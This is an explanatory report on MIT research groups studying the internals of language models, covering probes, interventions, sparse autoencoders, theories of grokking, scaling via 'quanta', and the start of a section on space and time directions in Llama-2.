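# MIT research groups studying language model internals and learned structure

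## The MIT groups and the basic methods

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a long series of simple numerical operations. Its settings are learned from examples rather than written by hand, so there is no record of what each one is for. Much of the research concerns language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Several groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) work in this field, with backgrounds in physics, language research, computer vision and AI safety. They sometimes write papers together but disagree about what counts as understanding a model.

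### The groups

Max Tegmark spent his first 25 years as a physicist working mainly on cosmology and quantum information. According to MIT's faculty page *Max Tegmark*, he now works mainly on the "physics of intelligence", using physics-based techniques to understand both brains and AI. UNLEASH's speaker biography *Max Tegmark* lists him as part of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, a National Science Foundation institute in the Boston area. The institute says its researchers build principles from fundamental physics into AI methods.

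The Tegmark AI Safety Group lists three increasingly ambitious aims: to diagnose, improve and guarantee the trustworthiness of AI systems. To provide that guarantee, which is an unusual aim, the group wants to extract what a network has learned and rebuild it in a form that allows formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the system does what its owners want. In *Max Tegmark*, a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he helped to found, Tegmark writes that he would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial. It is much easier to prove things about a short formula than about billions of numerical settings, which helps explain why the group looks for formulas, symmetries and conserved quantities inside networks. This also partly explains the interest in grokking, a network's sudden success on unseen data long after it has fitted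 its training data.

Jacob Andreas, a newly tenured associate professor in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), approaches the same networks through language. He leads the lab's Language and Intelligence group, or "Lingo", whose listed publications range from how language models track state to the vocalizations of sperm whales. In its *Advising statement*, MIT Lingo asks how language models work, what tools researchers need to understand them, and "what does understanding even mean?" *Learning the language of machine learning* (Zewe, 2026) reports that Andreas hopes to "train models to talk about themselves in a way that is accurate". Such models would make many of the tools for studying them from the outside unnecessary.

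The multimodal interpretability team, also at CSAIL, formed around Antonio Torralba, Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann. It is called "multimodal" because it studies models of images as well as text. According to its MIT CSAIL page, the team focuses on automated interpretability, in which neural models help to explain other neural models. In the abstract of his MIT thesis, *Automated interpretation of machine learning models*, Hernandez objects that interpretability has relied on human-led experiments or on human guesses about what a model has learned, and argues that automation allows fuller analysis without a person checking every step. Schwettmann adds, in Rising Stars in EECS's *Sarah Schwettmann*, that a technique that uses an AI system can improve as AI systems improve.

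Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group is a fourth neighbour, and interpretability is only one part of its work. In *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he describes his field as AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as their users, and society at large, would want them to. The group lists debugging and policy among its concerns. Stephen Casper did much of its interpretability work, including *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey with Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho and Hadfield-Menell. The group's publication list has a practical focus, with titles on diagnostics, a competition between interpretability tools, and red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults.

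This report also covers work by six other MIT researchers. Martin Rinard, a computer scientist, studies whether models trained on program text learn what the programs do. Yoon Kim, who studies natural language processing, has written several papers with Andreas. Phillip Isola, who works on computer vision, argues that different models converge on similar representations. The mathematician Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan develops ways to find concepts in a model's activations and use them to steer the model. The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan have worked together on tests of whether a model that predicts well has learned the structure behind its data.

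Several of these researchers have since left MIT. Ziming Liu, who in AIVO's *AI + Science* describes his "physics of AI" as an attempt to understand AI using physics, finished his doctorate under Tegmark in 2025 and is an assistant professor in Beijing, according to Tsinghua University's *Ziming LIU*. Michaud writes in *Eric J. Michaud* that he also finished his doctorate under Tegmark in 2025. Josh Engels left the same group and works at Google DeepMind, according to *Joshua Engels (Josh)* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Wes Gurnee, whose formal adviser was Dimitris Bertsimas but who also worked with Tegmark, joined Anthropic after his doctorate, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. Casper took his doctorate at MIT and is now an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to Harvard's *Stephen Casper*. The Weizmann Institute's *Getting into the "mind"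 of the machine* (2025) announced that the institute had recruited Rott Shaham and that she would arrive in autumn 2026. Schwettmann co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit interpretability organisation, and is its chief scientist. MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann* also lists her as a CSAIL research scientist, but it is unclear whether she still holds that post.

### From tokens to activations

Most current language models are transformers, which operate on lists of numbers called vectors. A separate program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network has a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. That row is the token's embedding, the learned vector that represents the token when it enters the network. Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in a family Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an embedding of 4,096 numbers for each.

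The vectors then pass through a series of layers (32 of them in Llama-2-7B). Each layer does two things. An attention step computes, for each position in the text, a weighted mix of information from that position and the earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector there. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately and adds its own result. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

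$$a_t = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = a_t + \mathrm{FeedForward}_\ell(a_t).$$

These vectors are the activations. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, but its activations depend on the context. "Bank" enters the network as the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank". Attention then mixes in information from the word before it, so the two activations diverge from layer to layer. If the network represents the meaning of "bank" in its sentence, that representation has to be in the activations.

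The 32 layers of Llama-2-7B produce about 1.3 million of these numbers for a prompt of ten tokens. A researcher with a copy of the model can print all of them, but they have no labels.

### Probes, and what their success shows

The simplest way to attach a label is a linear probe: a small model that predicts some property of the input from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, the probe has the form

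$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the property holds. The researcher runs many sentences through the language model, saves the activation $h_i$ for each, and labels each sentence $y_i = 1$ or $y_i = 0$. Training then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make

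$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\,\big]$$

as small as possible. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. For a property that is a number, such as a year, the probe drops the $\sigma$ and training minimizes squared error.

A linear probe's score on sentences outside the training set is the one that matters. In 4,096 dimensions, the probe can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, even a random one, so high accuracy on the training sentences may mean nothing.

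The probe is limited to a weighted sum because activations carry a great deal of information about the text, and a large nonlinear probe could compute the property from that information. If a linear probe succeeds, the information was already laid out in a simple way, with the property changing along the direction $w$. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues restricted the probe further, allowing it to use only $k$ of a layer's neurons (the individual numbers in its activations). At $k=1$, the method locates single neurons that are highly relevant to a feature.

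Even a perfect probe score on new sentences shows only that the information is present. The later layers might not use it, or the probe might have picked up something that is merely correlated with the property. In a review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Ortega, Bloom and colleagues (2025) warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. Rott Shaham makes a similar distinction, telling the Weizmann Institute that researchers do not fully understand how models represent information or how they use it. A model can even represent one thing and output another. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a 2023 paper by Kevin Liu, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Andreas on the Algorithmic Alignment Group's list, examines outputs that disagree with internal representations of truthfulness.

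### Interventions

Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing it. They run the model up to some layer, replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If $v$ is the direction for past tense and the model uses it, the output should change in a way the researcher can predict. A sensible control is a random vector of the same length, since a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output. The same operation is called steering when it is used to strengthen or weaken a concept in a model's output.

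A probe and an intervention can give different results, as a toy example shows. Suppose a network reads a hotel review and either recommends the hotel or doesn't, and that its activation has two numbers, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. The first, $h_1$, is $+1$ for a favourable review and $-1$ for an unfavourable one. The second, $h_2$, is $+1$ for the past tense and $-1$ for the present. The network recommends the hotel with probability $\sigma(3h_1)$, so a favourable review in the past tense gives $h = (1, 1)$ and a probability of 0.95.

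A researcher trains a probe for tense and gets $w = (0, 4)$ and $b = 0$. The probe's estimate is 0.98 for every past-tense review and 0.02 for every present-tense one, so it classifies every review correctly. If the researcher then changes $h_2$ from $+1$ to $-1$ and leaves $h_1$ alone, the probe's estimate drops to 0.02, but the recommendation stays at 0.95 because $h_2$ isn't in the formula for the output. The network encodes tense but doesn't use it. Making the same change to $h_1$ instead lowers the recommendation from 0.95 to 0.05.

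Interventions can also mislead, as the same toy example shows. Suppose that every favourable review in the probe's training set happened to be in the past tense, and every unfavourable one in the present. The only activations in the set are then $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Training that starts from zero weights will settle on equal parts of each coordinate, say $w = (2,2)$, and the "tense" probe will again look perfect. If a researcher pushes $(1,1)$ against that direction until it reaches $(-1,-1)$, the recommendation collapses. The researcher wrongly concludes that the network relies on tense, because the push also changed sentiment. A favourable review in the present tense would have exposed the mistake, because there $w \cdot h = 0$ and the probe gives even odds for the two tenses.

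A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information, in which case editing only one copy would not change the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find features without labels. Ortega and colleagues describe two ideas behind SAEs. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

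The SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In a common version,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss $L$ is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes large feature strengths, driving most of them to zero, which makes the code sparse. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one candidate feature, and there may be many times more candidate features than entries in the activation.

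A two-dimensional example shows why sparsity matters. Three feature directions of length one lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each. If the activation equals the first direction, the dot products are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU turns them into $1, 0, 0$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation perfectly. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without loss when only one is active at a time. If the first and second features are active together at full strength, the encoder returns $\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0$, and the rebuilt activation has half the length it should.

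Real SAEs leave errors too, and anything in the error is missing from the list of features. People or other models still have to name the features that do appear, by looking at the texts that activate each one. An SAE also doesn't show whether the network uses the features it finds. Its loss rewards a good copy of the activation, including the parts that later layers ignore, so in the hotel network it would find tense as readily as sentiment. Only an intervention would show which of them the network uses.

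### Where the groups part

Tegmark's group looks for simple laws or geometric structure in the numbers a network learns. Andreas's group studies what a model represents about the speaker and the situation behind a text. The multimodal interpretability team believes AI systems should design and run much of the work of explaining other AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Casper judge an explanation by what somebody can do with it, such as finding a trojan (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) that a simpler baseline method would have missed.

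A researcher could hold all four views at once, but they lead to disagreements about whether a given explanation succeeded. Experiments can bear on these disagreements. One question is whether training led two networks that give the same answers to the same algorithm. Others are whether a concept is really one direction in activation space, and whether separately trained models arrive at the same arrangement of concepts. Researchers also need to decide how much a probe must recover, and how much an intervention must change, before they can say that a language model has learned a "world model". A further question is whether an explanation that looks elegant improves anyone's understanding of the model if it doesn't help them find faults that a method that takes less effort would have missed.

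## The physics view: simple laws govern what networks learn

A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density without following any single molecule. Tegmark's group hopes to find a few variables that similarly determine what a neural network will learn, and to ignore the rest. Physicists call such a simplified model an effective theory. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) presents its effective theory as a step towards a "statistical physics of deep learning" that would connect small-scale changes in a network's numbers with its overall behaviour. This is a stronger claim than saying that networks contain patterns, because such a theory should forecast how much data a network needs and how long it will take to learn, and those forecasts can turn out wrong.

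### Grokking

The group's first test case was grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. The networks received each number as an unrelated symbol, so at the start 41 was no closer to 42 than to 7. In the best-known run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 reached near-perfect accuracy on that half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly everything right.

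The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments. But the famous division run used no weight decay, which poses a difficulty for some later theories.

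Liu and colleagues asked why networks generalize on these tables at all, when memorizing the training half would satisfy the training objective just as well. They also asked why the time to generalize rises sharply as the data shrinks towards a critical amount, and under what conditions generalization comes late.

### Parallelograms

Liu and colleagues replaced the transformer with a toy network that learns ordinary addition of the numbers $0$ to $p-1$. Each number $i$ has a trainable embedding $\mathbf{E}_i$. The network adds two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small feed-forward network:

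$$(i,j) \mapsto \mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_i + \mathbf{E}_j).$$

The correct output for each answer is a fixed random vector, $\mathbf{Y}_{i+j}$. The network adds embeddings by design, so it only has to learn where to place them and how to map their sums to the correct outputs.

Suppose the training set contains both $5+9$ and $6+8$. If the network fits it perfectly, then

$$\mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_5+\mathbf{E}_9) = \mathbf{Y}_{14} = \mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_6+\mathbf{E}_8).$$

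If the decoder never gives two different inputs the same output, the inputs must be equal, so $\mathbf{E}_5+\mathbf{E}_9 = \mathbf{E}_6+\mathbf{E}_8$. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, and the step from 5 to 6 is the same vector as the step from 8 to 9.

The network can answer questions it has never seen because these equations combine. Suppose $5+9$ is left out of the training set. Training on $2+9$ and $3+8$ forces $\mathbf{E}_9-\mathbf{E}_8 = \mathbf{E}_3-\mathbf{E}_2$, and training on $3+5$ and $2+6$ forces $\mathbf{E}_3-\mathbf{E}_2 = \mathbf{E}_6-\mathbf{E}_5$. Together they give $\mathbf{E}_5+\mathbf{E}_9 = \mathbf{E}_6+\mathbf{E}_8$ again. A network that has learned $6+8=14$ will therefore answer $5+9$ correctly, because the decoder receives the same vector in both cases.

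With enough of these equations, the points must lie in an evenly spaced row, $\mathbf{E}_k = \mathbf{a} + k\mathbf{b}$. For $p=6$, eight well-chosen sums out of the 21 possible are enough to guarantee this.

To measure how far a network has got, Liu and colleagues defined a representation quality index (RQI). It is the number of parallelograms present in the embeddings, within a small tolerance, divided by the number that correct addition allows:

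$$\mathrm{RQI}(\mathbf{R}) = \frac{|P(\mathbf{R})|}{|P_0|}.$$

Evenly spaced embeddings score 1, and random ones almost certainly score 0. When each embedding was a single number, the accuracy the researchers calculated from the parallelograms alone agreed well with the accuracy they measured.

### The effective loss

The next step was to drop the decoder and the real training loss altogether. Liu and colleagues assumed that the embeddings, after normalization, simply roll downhill on

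$$\ell_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{Z_0}\cdot\frac{1}{|P_0(D)|}\sum_{q\in P_0(D)} \lVert\Delta_q\rVert^2, \qquad Z_0=\sum_k\lVert\mathbf{E}_k\rVert^2 ,$$

where $P_0(D)$ is the set of parallelograms that the training set $D$ demands, and $\Delta_q$ is the gap by which parallelogram $q$ fails to close. For the pair $5+9$ and $6+8$, the gap is $(\mathbf{E}_5+\mathbf{E}_9)-(\mathbf{E}_6+\mathbf{E}_8)$. The embeddings behave like particles that pull one another into parallelograms.

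Two conserved quantities, $Z_0$ and the sum $\mathbf{C}=\sum_k \mathbf{E}_k$, prevent the embeddings from all collapsing to zero, where every equation holds trivially. Doubling every embedding multiplies both the squared errors and $Z_0$ by four, which leaves $\ell_{\mathrm{eff}}$ unchanged. The loss therefore never pushes the embeddings to grow or shrink overall, so $Z_0$ stays constant. $\mathbf{C}$ stays constant only if it starts at zero, which it does because normalized embeddings have a mean of zero.

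The speed of learning comes from the same loss. Take embeddings with one number each and stack them into a list $\mathbf{R}$. Apart from an overall rescaling that keeps $Z_0$ fixed, the motion is

$$\frac{d\mathbf{R}}{dt} = -\mathbf{H}\mathbf{R}, \qquad \mathbf{R}(t)=\sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i e^{-\lambda_i t}.$$

Here $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error, divided by $Z_0$. Each eigenvector $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a pattern of displacement, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the rate at which that pattern fades. In increasing order, the first two eigenvalues are always zero, because shifting or stretching the whole row of points breaks no parallelogram. Every other pattern makes the spacing uneven. The slowest of these fades at the rate $\lambda_3$, so the network generalizes after a time of about $1/\lambda_3$.

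The case $p=4$ can be checked by hand. The possible equations come from $0+3=1+2$, $0+2=1+1$ and $1+3=2+2$. If the training set supplies only the equation from $0+3=1+2$, the network can put its four numbers at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6. The equation holds ($0+6=1+5$), but the positions for $0+2$ sum to 5 and those for $1+1$ sum to 2. Here $\lambda_3=0$, and the effective loss never corrects the uneven spacing. If the training set also supplies the equation from $0+2=1+1$, the one from $1+3=2+2$ follows, $\lambda_3$ rises to about $2.8/Z_0$, and the positions must be evenly spaced.

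This offers an explanation for the critical amount of data. Smaller training sets contain fewer equations, so $\lambda_3$ is smaller on average and the wait is longer. Below some threshold, $\lambda_3$ is usually zero, so the predicted wait is infinite.

### The test, and the four phases

For $p=10$ there are 55 different sums. The theory predicts that a random training set becomes likely to determine the whole row once it contains about 40% of them, or 22 sums. In real training runs, the number of steps needed to reach an RQI of 0.95 changed sharply at the same 40%. This is the paper's most impressive result, because the threshold follows from linear algebra on the list of training pairs, with nothing adjusted to fit the outcome. The theory also correctly predicted that networks would take fewer steps as the data grew, but its step counts matched the real ones only roughly. Liu and colleagues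 suspect this is because the theory leaves out the decoder.

The effective theory also can't explain why generalization comes late, because it omits the decoder and has no separate process of memorization. To study the delay, the researchers varied learning rates and weight decay and sorted the runs into four phases according to whether accuracy passed 90% within 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% | Held-out accuracy passes 90% | Delay between them |
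|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

In the resulting phase diagrams, grokking lies between comprehension and memorization. A decoder that learns much faster than the embeddings can memorize the answers while the embeddings are still badly arranged. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute grokking to poorly chosen training settings. In a transformer learning addition modulo 53, they removed the delay with a high rate of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and the network generalized in under 1,000 steps.

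The boundaries between the phases are conventions, though. Power and colleagues' division network needed close to a million steps to generalize, so by these definitions the most famous example of grokking would count as memorization.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their theory uses straight-line distance between sums of embeddings, but some decoders give the same answer across a whole wedge of the plane, so embeddings can work without forming exact parallelograms. The RQI is also too strict when embeddings have many dimensions. If embeddings were perfectly spaced along one dimension and random in the others, the index would be near zero even if the decoder ignored the random part. The transformer's embeddings formed a circle just as it began to generalize, but the researchers concede that it is hard to show that generalization happens *only* when there is such a structure.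 Even a clear circle would not show which algorithm the network runs, since the algorithms known as Clock and Pizza both use one.

### Omnigrok: a single variable

Unlike addition, photographs and film reviews have no known ideal arrangement of embeddings. So in *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied the weight norm $w$, which every network has and which is the length of the vector containing all its weights. They trained networks with $w$ held at a series of fixed values and recorded the losses. Plotted against $w$, the training loss is L-shaped, high for small $w$ and flat near zero above some value. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at some value $w_c$.

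A network that starts at $w_0 > w_c$ quickly fits its training data and arrives on the flat part of the L. The training loss now gives it almost no push in any direction. If weight decay of strength $\gamma$ is the only force left, the weights shrink exponentially:

$$w(t)\approx w_0e^{-\gamma t}, \qquad t_{\text{generalize}}\approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}.$$

Halving the weight decay should double the wait before a network generalizes. This inverse relation held over roughly two orders of magnitude in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113.

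The theory also suggests a way to produce grokking outside arithmetic, by using little data and starting with oversized weights. Liu and colleagues cut the MNIST collection of handwritten digits from 60,000 training images to 1,000, enlarged the initial weights, and saw a long delay before the network generalized. With six times the standard initial weights, a network classifying film reviews fitted its training set within about 100 steps but didn't start to generalize until around step 1,000. A network predicting a property of molecules grokked with initial weights three times the standard size. The researchers also largely removed the delay in the modular-addition transformer by holding its weight norm at 0.8 times the usual starting value, which made training and test accuracy rise almost together.

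Turning an effect on and off is much better evidence than a correlation. But the experiments outside arithmetic needed deliberately odd settings, the effect was weaker there, and the researchers saw no clear sign of grokking in large language models. Some of the results also didn't fit the theory. The molecule network grokked with zero weight decay, and on MNIST the networks with very low weight decay generalized sooner than the formula allows. Liu and colleagues attribute both to implicit regularization, a tendency of the training process itself to favour some solutions over others. That may be right, but then $\gamma$ isn't the only thing that determines how long generalization takes.

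They still needed representations to explain why networks with ordinary starting weights grok arithmetic but not MNIST. The decoder has to learn on the order of $p^2$ separate cases if the embeddings are scattered at random, but only about $p$ if they are in order. A weight norm that suits the scattered embeddings is therefore too large for the ordered ones. Raw images of digits are already arranged well enough for a network to classify most of them, so it has much less to discover late in training.

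### Rival explanations

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) explained grokking as competition between two circuits (sets of parts that together carry out a computation), one that memorizes the training examples and another that generalizes. Both fit the training data. The generalizing circuit takes longer to develop but is more efficient, meaning it gives the correct answer a high score with smaller weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training gradually shifts strength from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one.

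A memorizing circuit, unlike a generalizing one, has to store something new for nearly every extra example, so there should be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient. From this, Varma and colleagues made the surprising prediction that a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalize if training continues on a small enough subset of the same data. In their experiments, test accuracy dropped from perfect to near zero once the subset fell below a sharp threshold. As they had also predicted, the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay. They also looked for networks stuck between the two circuits and found at least 6 clear cases in 200 runs, including one that settled at 83% accuracy.

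Varma and colleagues argue that the effective theory can't explain such partial success. That claim seems too strong for the toy network, because if the training set forces only some of the parallelograms, the network answers only some of the unseen sums correctly. But Varma and colleagues saw the effect in transformers, for which Liu and colleagues had no comparable calculation.

The two groups' thresholds don't match either. *Omnigrok* puts the critical training set size at about 25% of all pairs for addition modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer. The 200 runs at DeepMind used between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, or 12 to 16%, and some generalized fully after millions of passes through the data. The set-ups differ, since the *Omnigrok* runs held the weight norm fixed, but the apparent threshold may also partly reflect how long researchers trained the networks.

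Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is its reliance on weight decay. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. The network grokked even though its weight norm rose, so a falling norm can't be the general cause of grokking.

Their alternative begins with what theorists call lazy training. If a network's weights $\mathbf{w}$ hardly move from their starting values $\mathbf{w}_0$, its output is approximately

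$$f(\mathbf{w},x)\approx f(\mathbf{w}_0,x)+\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} f(\mathbf{w}_0,x)\cdot(\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_0).$$

In lazy training, a network only reweights the features set by its random starting weights, while in rich training it changes the features themselves. Grokking occurs when a network first fits its training data lazily, using features poorly suited to the task, and only later learns better ones.

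Kumar and colleagues worked this out for a network learning a quadratic function of $D$ input numbers. A lazy network, whose features stay close to the initial ones, needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, while a rich network, which learns new features, needs only about $D$. Grokking is possible in between, where there is enough data for the rich solution to generalize but not the lazy one. They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the training data, so the network stays lazy for longer. Lowering the constant made grokking fade smoothly, even in the one-layer transformer that other researchers had used for modular addition. They think the large initial weights in *Omnigrok* caused grokking by making the networks lazy.

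This weakens the weight-norm theory but fits the group's earlier theory fairly well. A decoder that memorizes before the embeddings have moved is close to a lazy network, and parallelograms forming late is an example of late feature learning.

### What later work has changed

Evidence against weight norm as the cause of grokking has grown. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes some failures to grok to rounding errors. As a network grows more confident, the computer can no longer represent the tiny remaining probabilities of wrong answers, so the training signal vanishes and learning stops. With StableMax, a replacement for the usual formula that turns scores into probabilities, networks grokked on the common arithmetic tasks without any regularization and without the usual rapid fall in weight norm. On this account, weight decay helps grokking but isn't necessary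 for it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise describes the correlation between weight norm and grokking as widely observed but the causal link as unclear. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) had already called *Omnigrok*'s requirement that good solutions lie on a spherical shell too stringent. It also points out that none of the theories then available would explain grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network.

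The lazy-to-rich account now has firmer mathematical support. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyzes training in two stages, a fast one that ends at the lazy solution and a slow drift from there towards the rich one. Weight decay triggers or speeds up this drift. *Position* (2025), which argues for solving simple layered linear models before complicated ones, treats grokking as a special case of bad initialization. On this view, a network that starts in the rich regime generalizes without the delay. Liu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their phase diagrams three years earlier.

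Researchers are still arguing over the details in 2026. The subtitle of *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) is "Weight Decay induces Feature Learning", which would give weight decay a role in the transition from lazy to rich learning. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) separates the learning of a representation from the learning of its readout, much as the toy model separated the embeddings from the decoder. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) audits the measures researchers apply to representations in grokking networks. Its title implies that a network measured at the moment of generalization may not have finished changing.

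The older of the group's two theories has held up better. Most later accounts keep its idea that networks generalize late because they learn a good representation late. The weight norm, which the newer theory emphasized, now looks like one of several factors that control the delay. The effective theory's exact equations still apply only to a toy network.

### From discrete skills to smooth scaling

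The group's most ambitious law concerns how language models improve as they grow. Their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$, but particular abilities often seem to appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that both patterns arise because knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not.

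Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the $k$th most useful one matters for a fraction $p_k$ of all predictions, where

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

and $\zeta$ is just the constant that makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose each prediction depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

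$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n}p_k + b\sum_{k>n}p_k \approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The last step replaces the sum over unlearned quanta with an integral. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to $N$, and the reducible part of the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, it learns about $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta from $D$ training examples, so the loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The same exponent applies to training steps if rarer quanta take proportionally longer to learn.

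Michaud and colleagues first tested this idea on data built to satisfy its assumptions. The data consisted of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, and the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that it does so in language.

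For language they used Pythia, EleutherAI's family of models of different sizes. Across the six smaller models, loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, or about 17% for each tenfold increase in parameters. They left out the seventh and largest model, which was off the curve. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the quanta should follow a power law with an exponent of $-1.083$.

Nobody has a list of a language model's quanta, so the researchers approximated one. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and computed the gradient for each, which describes how changing each weight would affect the loss on that token. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that the model probably uses the same mechanism to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. On a log-log plot of group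 size against rank, the slope was about $-1.24$.

Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of that slope at 0.2 or more, so they count it as compatible with the prediction. It is, but the range is wide enough to fit very different predictions too. Slopes from $-1.04$ to $-1.44$ correspond to values of $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.44, and at the upper end a tenfold increase in parameters would cut the reducible loss by nearly two thirds. The method also assumes one quantum per token, but in the scaling curves for most tokens, loss improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump. The researchers explain this by saying that most tokens draw on many quanta, which preserves the hypothesis but makes it harder to refute. They call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and grant that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

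*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another at equal intervals when training uses an adaptive optimizer, a method that adjusts the step size for each weight. The number of skills learned then grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the two exponents are equal, which agrees better with published scaling laws. Both models fail when the frequency of the $k$th skill is proportional to $1/k$, because they then predict no benefit from more parameters. Pythia's implied exponent of 1.083 is close enough to that case to be a concern. For that case, the paper proposes a third model, "Geometry", which gives more realistic exponents.

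## Space, time and truth as directions in Llama-2

The toy network that learned addition arranged its numbers as evenly spaced points on a line. In October 2023, Tegmark co-wrote two papers arguing that large language models arrange some facts about the real world almost as simply. One paper was about where places are and when things happened, and the other was about whether statements are true. Both used Meta's Llama-2 models. Newer models have long since superseded these, but the two papers are still the group's strongest evidence that a fact can correspond to a direction in activation space.

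### Reading a map from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They collected three sets of places with coordinates and three sets of people, works and events with dates. One set of places covered the whole world and contained cities, lakes, buildings and other places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 and were dated by year of death. The songs, films and books came out between 1950 and 2020, and the *New York Times* headlines ran from 2010 to 2020.

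They ran each name through the model and saved the activation at every layer for the name's last token, the first position where the model has processed the whole name. So that this token wouldn't reveal the answer, they rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County".

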